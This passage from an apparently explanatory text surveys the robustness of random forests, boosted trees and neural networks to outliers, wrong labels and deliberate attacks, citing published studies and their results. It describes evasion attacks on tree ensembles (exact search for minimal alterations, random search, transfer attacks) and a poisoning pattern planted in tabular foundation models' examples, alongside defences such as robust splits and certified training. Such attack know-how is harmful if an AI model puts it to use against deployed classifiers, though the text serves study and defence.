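The absolute-error version starts from the median target. Each tree then fits only the signs of the remaining errors, +1 or −1, and each leaf outputs the median of the errors in it. In the rent example, the starting prediction is \$1,600 and the signs are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the tree splits at 50 whether the last rent is \$2,600 or \$26,000. But with the \$26,000 rent, the leaf for larger flats contains only two errors, 400 and 24,400, and their median is 12,400. The median protects a leaf only if most of the targets in it are right, so very small leaves are still at risk.

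The Huber version caps the size of each error at a threshold $\delta$ before fitting the tree. It resets $\delta$ in every round so that, by default, 90% of the remaining errors are smaller than $\delta$. This gives a breakdown point of roughly 10%, well below the median's 50%, but better accuracy on clean data.

Friedman compared the three versions on 100 artificial problems with 5,000 training examples each. The targets contained either normal noise or noise with many extreme values. This table shows how much larger each version's error was, on average, than that of the best version for each problem:

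| Loss | Normal noise | Noise with many extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2% | 364.6% |
| Absolute error | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Huber | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With normal noise, boosting with Huber's loss explained slightly less of the variation in the true function than boosting with squared error, a difference of less than one percentage point. With extreme noise, boosting with squared error explained only about 5% of the variation, while Huber's loss did much better.

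*Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) reports that standard XGBoost can be sensitive to outliers when it predicts numbers. The paper tests replacement loss functions from robust statistics, including some based on an outlier-resistant measure of how widely the errors are spread.

### Wrong labels in forests and AdaBoost

Class labels can be wrong, although they can't be extreme as rents can. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, all 21 training examples in a leaf belong to the same class, but each label has a 30% chance of being wrong. The majority label is then right about 97% of the time, compared with 84% for five examples and 70% for one. Large leaves therefore protect against label noise, but they also average over real differences between examples, which can reduce clean accuracy.

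The full-sized trees in a random forest have small leaves, so a single wrong label can change a tree's prediction. The forest relies on voting to limit the effect of these errors, since different trees have different wrong labels left out of their training samples and group an input with different training examples.

AdaBoost gives more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong, which can make later trees fit wrong labels. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the first tree predicts the true class of every example. AdaBoost counts the tree as wrong on the mislabelled 20% and multiplies their weight, relative to the others, by $0.8/0.2=4$. The mislabelled examples now have half the total weight, so the next tree can greatly reduce its weighted training error by fitting them.

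Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, observed this in practice. In a medical dataset with 560 mislabelled examples out of 2,800, the mislabelled examples' share of the weight quickly rose to one half. Dietterich also compared bagging with AdaBoost on nine datasets after making some of the labels wrong at random. The table gives the number of datasets on which each method was significantly better:

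| Wrong labels | Bagging better | AdaBoost better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 6 | 0 | 3 |

With 20% wrong labels, AdaBoost was also worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets. Dietterich had chosen datasets on which the methods already differed, and the statistical test tends to find too many differences, but neither problem probably explains such a complete reversal.

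Dietterich also tested trees that chose at random among the 20 best splits but used all the training data. With 20% wrong labels, bagging was better than this method on two datasets and tied with it on seven. Dietterich suggested that bagging benefits because each tree is trained without some of the wrong labels, which makes the trees more varied, but did not test this explanation directly.

This looks like a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight of Dietterich's 33 datasets and worse on only one. Random forests largely avoid the trade-off. In Breiman's experiments, a forest had a lower error than AdaBoost on 12 of 19 datasets with their original labels.

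Breiman then changed 5% of the training labels in nine datasets. In relative terms, AdaBoost's error rose by 21% on average and by 48.9% in the worst case, while the error of an ordinary random forest rose by 2% on average and by 7.9% at worst. On a dataset of votes by members of Congress, for example, AdaBoost's error rose from roughly 4.8% to 7.1%, and the forest's from 4.1% to 4.4%. On one biological dataset, however, the two methods' errors rose by about the same proportion.

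### When random noise defeats boosting

AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially, so a gentler loss might seem to be enough to solve the problem. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that it is not always enough. They studied methods that combine base classifiers $h_j$ by choosing voting weights $\alpha_j$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \phi\big(y_i F(x_i)\big),\qquad F(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j h_j(x)$$

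Here $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and $\phi$ is a smooth, convex loss that falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the given label. AdaBoost uses $\phi(z)=e^{-z}$, and LogitBoost uses $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which penalizes confident mistakes less heavily. For every such loss and every noise rate below 50%, there is a dataset that boosting learns perfectly with correct labels, but where it misclassifies half the examples when random noise flips the labels at that rate.

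Their dataset has only four examples, all from the positive class, and two features that also serve as the base classifiers. With one particular choice of scale, the examples are:

- one at (1, 0)
- one at (0.02, 0.1)
- two at (0.02, −0.02)

A classifier that uses only the first feature gets all four examples right. Now suppose that each label is wrong 10% of the time. The last three examples have small feature values, so confident predictions on them require large voting weights. But a large weight on the first feature makes the prediction at (1, 0) extremely confident, and the loss is then very high whenever that label is wrong. Weight on the second feature doesn't affect that prediction, because the example's second feature is zero. It improves the prediction at (0.02, 0.1) a lot and worsens the two at (0.02, −0.02) a little.

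With LogitBoost's loss, the best weights are about 2.5 and 9.3. The score of the last two examples is then $0.02\times2.5-0.02\times9.3\approx-0.14$, so the classifier gets both wrong. Neither stopping the training early nor limiting the total voting weight in advance prevents this kind of failure.

Long and Servedio also tested a similar problem with 4,000 examples, 21 features and 10% label noise. Without this noise, a simple majority vote of the features would have classified every example correctly. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for a third method that limits how fast the weights of misclassified examples can grow.

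The theorem does not cover every kind of boosting. One exception is boosting with a non-convex loss, which lets the method stop fitting examples that it keeps getting wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) supports this approach with experiments on one such method, BrownBoost. Long and Servedio also point to methods that arrange base classifiers in a branching structure instead of adding their votes. These methods can provably tolerate random label noise.

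Using trees also avoids this failure. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that the failure comes from combining the features in a single weighted sum, not from convex losses or boosting as such. A tree can put each distinct input from the four-example dataset in its own leaf. In every leaf 90% of the labels are positive, so LogitBoost's loss is lowest at a score of $\log 9\approx 2.2$, and the tree classifies all four examples correctly. The paper also proves that boosting trees or several other flexible models finds the best possible classifier on this data at any noise rate below 50%.

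Their proof assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it does not show how well boosted trees predict new examples. With limited data, the same flexibility lets trees memorise wrong labels. Long and Servedio's theorem therefore shows what can go wrong in a particular worst case, but is little help in predicting how XGBoost will perform on ordinary tabular data.

A convex loss can also resist random label noise if it does not level off at zero. The "unhinged" loss, $1-z$, makes a linear classifier follow the direction of the average labelled example. Randomly flipping labels shortens this average but does not change its direction. However, *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) shows that this classifier can perform as poorly as random guessing, even on simple data with correct labels.

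### Wrong labels in modern gradient boosting

Gradient boosting for classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which limits each example's influence because the remaining error can never exceed 1. AdaBoost has no such limit, and a misclassified example's weight grows from about 20 at a score of −3 to about 400 at −6.

A minority of wrong labels can supply much of the training signal. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the model gives every example's true class a probability of 95%. The mislabelled examples contribute $0.1\times0.95=0.095$ to the average error signal, while the correctly labelled examples contribute only $0.9\times0.05=0.045$. *ITBoost* (2026) argues that all the leading boosting methods are vulnerable to wrong labels because large gradients drive their training.

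The two signals balance when the model gives the true class a probability of 90%. If the trees can't separate the mislabelled examples from their neighbours, the model converges to that probability and still predicts the correct class. Large enough trees, or enough of them, can isolate the mislabelled examples and memorise their wrong labels.

Stopping training early can prevent much of this memorisation. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) found that boosted trees with early stopping were naturally fairly robust, especially when the errors were spread evenly over the classes. Evenly spread errors partly cancel out, but errors that always replace one class with the same other class look like a real pattern.

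The same paper tested methods that find suspicious labels and then correct or remove them. Some identified wrong labels with 99% accuracy on an income dataset. But in one test with 30% systematic errors, cleaning lowered prediction accuracy from 76.94% to between 72.60% and 74.60%. Cleaning can remove difficult but correct examples or replace correct labels with wrong ones, so detecting errors well on one dataset doesn't guarantee better predictions on another.

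### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set with a random one. With the same training settings, a standard network still learned the assigned label for all 50,000 training images, and this took only moderately longer than learning the true labels. On new images it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

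They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ features. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than most image networks have. The proof does not show that a network of this size can fit the labels smoothly, which takes far more parameters according to Bubeck and Sellke's law.

A network can still be useful when a few of its training labels are wrong. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual exceptions. When some labels are wrong, accuracy on clean test images therefore rises at first, then falls as the network begins to fit the errors. Dropout and similar methods can slow this memorisation with little harm to learning from correct labels.

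A likely reason is that the correct labels are consistent. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and the errors are evenly spread, 60% of the horse images still have the label "horse", while each wrong class gets only about 4.4% of them. The correctly labelled images all change the network's weights in similar directions, and the effects of the wrong labels largely cancel. If all the wrong labels were "deer", 40% of the horse images would have that label, and the errors would affect training much more.

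Developers can use this order of learning by stopping early, as they do with boosting. They need a held-out set to choose when to stop, but its labels need not be perfect. If 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are randomly flipped, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 74% on average, and one that is 95% accurate scores 77%. Both scores are too low and the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the better model still tends to score higher.

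### Comparing forests, boosting and networks

*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compared all three kinds of model on one task as more labels were flipped. The random forest was very accurate with clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. Gradient boosting was more robust than the random forest and about as robust as a simple neural network.

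This doesn't contradict Breiman's result, since he compared forests with AdaBoost and changed only 5% of the labels. A forest's small leaves may also become a disadvantage at high noise rates, because the smaller trees normally used in gradient boosting average over more examples in each leaf. The comparison covers only one task, though, and larger leaves might have helped the forest.

Networks also did well in *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), which compares them with recursive feature machines, a method that learns which features matter without a neural network. The task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The two methods performed about equally well with correct labels, but when 32% of the labels were wrong, the network's test accuracy was 68 percentage points higher.

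The same study trained a simpler model on the internal features that a network had learned with 16% wrong labels. This model was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level tested, and better than the network. The wrong labels had apparently harmed the network's final answers more than its internal features. But features learned with 32% wrong labels were less useful.

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. They predict new rows from labelled rows supplied at the time of use. *TabICLv2* (2026) introduced one such model and tested it on six two-class datasets, replacing up to half of the training labels with random ones. The model tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods. About half of the random labels would have been right by chance, so at most about 25% of the training labels were wrong. *TabPFN* (2025) found that another tabular foundation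 model was robust to label noise on two artificial problems. With clean labels and more than 2,000 training examples, that model also matched the best possible classifier, so on those problems its robustness did not reduce its accuracy with clean labels.

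## Random forests and boosted trees under deliberate attack

Random forests and boosted trees can be as easy to fool as neural networks, and in one comparison on handwritten digits they were the easiest to fool of the models tested. Attacks that estimate gradients can miss this weakness and make boosted trees look almost perfectly robust. Developers can train much more robust trees, with a loss of clean accuracy that ranges from nothing on some datasets to 8.5 percentage points on another.

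### How a small change flips many trees

A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so an attacker looks for a small change to the input that crosses thresholds in many trees at once.

Suppose a forest of 100 trees votes on a loan application from someone with an income of \$30,250, and 60 trees vote to approve it. Eleven of those 60 would switch to rejection if the income fell below a threshold, which varies by tree between \$30,000 and \$30,200. Lowering the income by \$300, about 1%, crosses all 11 thresholds, and the forest rejects the application by 51 votes to 49.

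Thresholds often cluster like this because the trees learn from similar data. The usual algorithm also does not account for the distance between training examples and a threshold, so a split can score well even if some examples lie very close to it.

In images of handwritten digits, for example, more than 80% of the pixels are completely black or white. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ordinary boosted trees put many of their thresholds very close to these two values. If a tree tests whether a pixel's brightness is above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can change the result for a black pixel by adding a trace of grey that nobody would notice.

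### Finding the smallest alteration

Thresholds also make an exact search possible. They divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, with a constant output within each box, so an attacker only needs to find the nearest box with a different output.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote this search as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. For each threshold $\tau_k$ of a feature, a variable $p_k$ is 1 if the altered feature is below $\tau_k$ and 0 otherwise. For each leaf, a variable $l_i$ is 1 if the altered input ends up there and 0 otherwise. If $v_i$ is the score stored in leaf $i$ and the original input $x$ has a negative total score, the problem is

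$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_K,\qquad \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tree}} l_i=1,\qquad \sum_{\text{all } i} v_i\,l_i\ge 0$$

The first condition keeps the tests on each feature consistent, since a value below 30 is also below 50. The second makes the input reach exactly one leaf in each tree, and the third reverses the ensemble's answer. Further conditions link each leaf to the thresholds along its branch. The solver can rule out large groups of boxes without checking each box.

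This can still take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input at all has a positive score is NP-complete. A fast method for every such case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes one tree, which outputs +1 if the clause is satisfied and minus the total number of clauses if it isn't. With 13 clauses, a choice that satisfies all of them scores 13, but any failure lowers the total to $12-13=-1$ or less. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the puzzle.

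Ensembles trained on real data are often easier to search. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten twos from sixes. They took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest alteration to each image that would change each model's answer. They measured size in four ways: the number of pixels changed, the total change, the Euclidean length and the largest change to any one pixel.

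The random forest misclassified only 0.20% of the test images, and the boosted trees and a small neural network each misclassified 0.25%. Yet by all four measures, the forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to fool. Two linear classifiers were harder to fool, although they misclassified 1.5% of the images.

The comparison slightly favors the neural network, because the exact search always finds the smallest alteration that fools a tree ensemble, while the gradient attack on the network may have missed smaller ones. But another model, built from many linear classifiers, also allowed an exact search. It was as accurate as the forest and, like the network, harder to fool.

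Kantchelian and colleagues point out that this result fits poorly with the idea that models are fragile because they are nearly linear, since boosted trees are extremely nonlinear.

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees on the same twos and sixes, with the same number and depth of trees. On average, changing each pixel by at most 0.064, or about 16 of 255 steps, was enough to fool the model. Researchers often allow changes of up to 0.3 for digits. At that limit, Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary boosted trees with 99.6% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 10.4%.

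### Why gradient-estimating attacks fail

A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, but a black-box attacker can try to estimate one by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the loss changes. In the loan example, raising or lowering the income by \$10 doesn't change any tree's output, so the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker can't tell from this estimate which way to change the income, although a change of \$300 would reverse the decision.

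This is gradient masking, and it comes from the structure of trees, so it occurs even if no developer has added a defence.

Random search avoids the problem by trying larger changes and keeping those that make the correct answer less likely. It can make progress even when no single step changes the final answer. If one change flips three of the 11 trees in the loan example, the vote for approval falls from 60 to 57, and the search continues from there.

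### Results on four security datasets

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how much the choice of attack matters. They trained random forests and XGBoost models to detect phishing websites and three kinds of malicious network traffic. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change each by at most 0.3.

Their main score is accuracy under attack, averaged over ten limits from 0 to 0.3. The average includes the accuracy without an attack, so it is higher than the robust accuracy at the largest limit. The table gives the scores for three black-box attacks. Boundary search uses only the model's final decisions to search for the nearest point where they change.

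| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Gradient estimation | Random search | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | Random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Phishing websites | XGBoost | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network attacks) | Random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 84.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network attacks) | XGBoost | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% | 80.6% |
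| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 99.8% | 67.9% | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 99.8% | 97.3% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 61.9% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.7% | 43.8% | 89.4% |

On the phishing data, gradient estimation hardly affected XGBoost, while random search reduced its average accuracy to 36.2%. Someone who tested only with gradient estimation would conclude that the model was almost immune.

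The scores in the table come from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison between these two attacks on XGBoost with five random seeds. The average difference was between 53 and 58 points on every dataset and varied little from seed to seed, which makes this the most reliable result in the study.

On the phishing data, increasing the gradient-estimating attack from 20 steps to 200 left XGBoost's score at 92.0% and lowered the forest's slightly, from 84.3% to 82.0%. Both models' outputs are constant between thresholds, but the forest's deeper trees contain many more thresholds, so a small trial change is probably more likely to cross one.

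Attacks that don't use gradients can also miss a model's weaknesses. On UNSW-NB15, the forest scored 84.4% against boundary search but only 18.4% against random search. Even the lowest scores are upper bounds, since random search had only 150 queries and a stronger attack might reduce them further.

Neither kind of ensemble was consistently more robust. Under random search, the random forest was far ahead of the boosted trees on the phishing data but about 11 points behind on UNSW-NB15. It led by 2 and 5 points on the other two datasets. Those leads are too small to rank the two methods, because the attacks used only 300 test examples (120 for boundary search) and the forest's score on the phishing data differed by more than 2 points between two evaluations in the same paper.

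Rajhans and Khawarev also tested a neural network on two of the datasets. On the phishing data, its clean accuracy was 85.7% and its average accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 61.0%. Comparing the second figure with XGBoost's 36.2% can't establish which model is more robust, because the network was tested only against white-box gradient attacks and the trees only against black-box attacks.

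The network's scores also depended on the attack's settings. Projected gradient descent, normally the stronger method, did less damage than the one-step attack at the standard settings. These allowed ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by only 0.1 in total, a third of the largest limit. With steps of 0.05 or more, projected gradient descent became the stronger attack.

None of the attacks had to produce realistic data. Someone who builds a phishing page can choose most of its features freely, but the features of network traffic depend on each other. For example, the number of bytes in a connection limits how many packets it can contain. Some of the altered traffic records could therefore never occur, so a real attacker would have fewer options.

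Even attacks that failed to change XGBoost's decisions could change the explanations for them. Security analysts often use scores that estimate how much each feature contributed to an alert. The gradient estimation attack shifted these scores considerably, although most of the predictions stayed correct.

### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues ran the same attack on XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The task was again to detect malicious network traffic, using two datasets with 75 and 114 features. Each model learned from 2,000 labelled rows, and all three classified more than 99% of unaltered test rows correctly.

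Nassiri and colleagues used a transfer attack. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its predictions, used the network's gradients to alter rows until they fooled it, and then tried those rows on the real model. As a control, they also changed every feature by a random amount within the same limit, to separate the effect of well-chosen alterations from general sensitivity to noise.

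On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct answers at a limit of 0.5 standard deviations, while random noise of the same size changed 26.1%. The gap between the attack and noise was largest, at 52 percentage points, when the limit was 0.1 standard deviations. At the limits where they were most vulnerable, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL had similar gaps of 54.3 and 51.4 points.

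On CIC-IDS2017, the other dataset, the attack's success rate against TabICL exceeded the noise control's by 35.1 points at a limit of 0.05 but by only 0.6 points at 0.5. At the larger limit, random changes fooled the model almost as often as deliberate ones, so a high success rate there mainly shows that TabICL was sensitive to any disturbance of that size.

XGBoost's sensitivity to noise is more surprising, because small random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum. They may not cancel in a tree ensemble. If many trees have similar thresholds for one feature, a random change to that feature can switch the branch taken in all of them at once. Adding noise to 114 features at the same time makes this more likely.

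These results do not rank the three models. The imitation networks agreed with the real models on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, but a smooth network can't reproduce every jump in a tree ensemble's output. An attack designed for trees might fool XGBoost more often. The attacker could also change every feature independently, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's study.

Tabular foundation models have another weak point, because they take labelled examples as input when making predictions. Nassiri and colleagues inserted an artificial pattern into some of these examples and labelled them harmless. With ten such examples among 2,000 on CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 classified as harmless 95.9% of the malicious rows that contained the pattern, and TabICL 99.7%. XGBoost classified none of them as harmless, but it had trained on clean data, so this does not show that it would resist the same tampering in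 its training set.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) required altered rows to contain only possible combinations of values. They measured accuracy only on the class that an attacker would want to escape. On a credit-scoring dataset, the attacks reduced this accuracy to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust of the neural networks trained specifically for the task.

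Rows that fooled the foundation models often fooled random forests and XGBoost too. An attacker can therefore use a foundation model as a ready-made substitute for a tree ensemble, without estimating the ensemble's gradient.

### A high success rate without a size limit

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that has access only to a model's decisions and concentrates on the features that contribute most to them. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model, including random forests, XGBoost and logistic regression, on all five datasets.

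But the paper states no limit on the total size of an alteration, and it does not report how large the successful alterations were. The attack used a step size of 0.1 and at most ten steps. Almost any model changes its answer if an attacker can change the input enough, so these success rates are weak evidence about robustness to small changes.

Some alterations may also have changed the correct answer. One of the datasets describes finished games of noughts and crosses, and changing a single square can change who has won. Another gives the weights on the two sides of a balance and their distances from the centre, which determine which way it tips. A model that changes its answer after such an alteration may be right, so the attack's 100% success rate on both datasets does not show that the models failed.

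### Retraining on altered examples

The simplest way to harden a tree ensemble is to add attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. Rajhans and Khawarev used random search to generate altered copies equal to a quarter of the original training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under random search rose from 37.2% to 75.5%, while its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

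Retraining helped the forests less. On UNSW-NB15, average accuracy rose from 18.4% to 34.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On the phishing data, retraining made the forest slightly less robust and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The researchers suspect that the added alterations were too large for a model that was already fairly robust.

Because the same attack produced both the training examples and the test scores, some of the improvement may not hold against other attacks. An earlier experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues shows how serious this can be. In every round of boosting, they added digits with up to 28 of the 784 pixels altered. The resulting model misclassified 0.20% of clean images, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, and was the hardest of all their models to fool by changing a few pixels.

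But the model became easier to fool by all three other measures of size. Training against large changes to a few pixels had made it more sensitive to small changes across many. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method was also limited because boosting never revises its earlier trees, so the first few remain fragile even if the later ones learn from attacked examples. Adversarial training of a neural network avoids this problem because it updates all the weights together.

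### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen and colleagues instead made every split robust from the first tree. Their method scores a split by how well it would separate the training examples after an attacker had moved them. Only examples within the perturbation limit of the threshold can switch sides.

They illustrate the idea with ten points. One split classifies eight of them correctly, but every point lies so close to it that an attacker could cause all ten to be misclassified. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct after any permitted change. The ordinary algorithm chooses the first split and the robust one chooses the second.

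Trying every way to move the examples would take far too long, so for boosted trees the method checks only four cases:

$$\text{robust score}\approx\min\{S_{\text{unchanged}},\ S_{\text{all right}},\ S_{\text{all left}},\ S_{\text{swapped}}\}$$

In the earlier rent example, the best split was at 50 square metres, with a score of 144. Suppose an attacker can misstate each floor area by up to 12 square metres. The flats of 40 and 60 square metres can each end up on either side of the threshold. The score falls to about 65 if both move to the right, to 108 if both move to the left, and to 16 if they swap sides. The split's robust score is the lowest of these, 16.

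Chen and colleagues built this into XGBoost and tested it on 11 datasets, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives clean accuracy for six of them, along with the average size of the alteration that a black-box attack needed to fool each model:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Alteration needed, ordinary | Alteration needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
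| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.215 | 0.411 |
| Webspam (spam web pages) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

On digits and clothing, the robust model was much harder to fool and lost no clean accuracy. On breast cancer, the robust model classified only two more of the 137 clean test cases correctly. On HIGGS and cod-rna, the robust models lost 5.1 and 8.5 points of clean accuracy, with much smaller gains in robustness.

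The type of feature probably explains part of this difference. When most pixels are black or white, a threshold near the middle of the range separates them about as well as one near the end, but an attacker has to change a pixel much more to cross it. Continuous measurements may have no such gap between values, so moving a threshold away from some examples brings it closer to others.

The limit used in training also matters. Chen and colleagues trained the cod-rna model to resist changes of up to 0.2. This training reduced its accuracy, yet changes of about 0.06 were still enough to cause errors.

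*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) also chooses splits by their loss under attack, based on a formal description of what the attacker can do. It reports that on three datasets the resulting ensembles were accurate and almost unaffected by attacks.

### Boosted trees with a guarantee

Chen and colleagues' four cases are an approximation, so their training method does not guarantee robustness. Andriushchenko and Hein developed a method that does. It uses the inequality from the discussion of voting, which shows that attacking the whole ensemble can do no more damage than attacking each tree separately. The sum of the trees' worst outputs is therefore a lower bound on the ensemble's score for the correct class.

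An evaluator can easily find a single tree's worst output by checking only the leaves that an attacker can reach. Suppose three trees contribute +2, +1.5 and +1 to the correct class on the original input, and their worst outputs within the attacker's limit are +1, −0.5 and +0.5. The worst outputs sum to +1, which is still positive, so no permitted alteration can fool the ensemble.

If the sum is negative, the result is uncertain, because there may be no single alteration that is the worst for every tree.

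Andriushchenko and Hein's training method chooses each new tree to reduce the loss calculated from this bound. For decision stumps, which are trees with one split, they can calculate the exact worst case instead. Each stump depends on a single feature, so they can find the worst change to each feature separately and add up the results.

They tested boosted trees on eight two-class problems and measured robust accuracy with an exact search. The figures are therefore the true robust accuracy on the test data, which is rarely available for neural networks:

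| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 19.0% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% | 72.7% | 44.8% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6% | 93.1% | 62.4% | 78.7% |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 98.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 10.4% | 96.2% |
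| Sandals and trainers, 0.1 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 and roadworks, 8/255 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Traffic signs, speed limits 30 and 70, 8/255 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 79.1% |

Robust training lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on breast cancer, digits and one pair of traffic signs. The drop was 1.7 to 1.9 points on sandals versus trainers and on the other pair of signs, and 3.5 to 4.6 points on cod-rna and diabetes. Clean accuracy generally fell further when Andriushchenko and Hein trained for larger perturbation limits.

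Ordinary trees were sometimes robust already. On the first pair of traffic signs, they classified 94.0% of images correctly under the worst possible attack at 8/255. Robust training raised that figure by only 1.3 points and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 1.7 points. A developer who measured the ordinary model's robustness first might decide not to harden it.

The new method was more robust than Chen and colleagues' on all eight problems, though often slightly less accurate on clean data. It was also more robust than adversarial training with a random-search attack. With neural networks, adversarial training usually works better than methods that provide a guarantee. Trees seem to be different because the bound is so close to the true worst case. On these eight problems, the bound underestimated the robust accuracy of Andriushchenko and Hein's own models by at most half a percentage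 point.

The bound is also much faster to calculate than an exact search. For a model that recognises all ten digits, the exact search over the test set took 5.5 days and gave a robust accuracy of 87.5%, while the bound took 4.6 seconds and guaranteed at least 84.2%. Training is slower than usual. In the worst case, its computation grows with the square of the number of training examples, while XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly.

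### Comparison with convolutional networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with convolutional networks, a standard type of neural network for images, that other researchers had trained to provide guarantees. The table shows the network with the highest guaranteed accuracy in each comparison:

| Images and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
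| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 97.32% | 87.54% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Convolutional network | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Boosted trees | 85.85% | 76.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional network | 85.50% | 69.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 41.54% | 25.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Convolutional network | 49.49% | 32.04% |

Trees that test one pixel at a time come remarkably close to convolutional networks here, but the developers of those networks had accepted a clean accuracy below 50% on CIFAR-10 to obtain a guarantee. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that training for a guarantee at such large limits had restricted the networks so heavily that they performed no better than simple trees.

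Networks without a guarantee do far better on the same photographs, and the best reach about 74% accuracy under attack. That figure is an upper bound, so it is not strictly comparable to a guaranteed accuracy. Even so, the gap is too large for boosted trees to be a serious option for robust recognition of photographs.

Robust neural networks had no established benchmark in 2019 on tabular data, where trees are most useful. Andriushchenko and Hein used images mainly because other researchers had published results on them.

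### Ensembles that are easy to check

Another approach is to restrict an ensemble's structure so that an evaluator can calculate its robustness quickly. The hardness proof of Kantchelian and colleagues shows why this can work. In their logic puzzle, the same true-or-false value appears in many clauses, so many trees test the same feature at the same threshold. The search is hard because changing that feature to satisfy one tree can break another.

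Boosted stumps avoid the conflict because each stump tests only one feature. The verifiable ensembles of Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, described earlier, avoid it by keeping different trees' thresholds for the same feature far apart.

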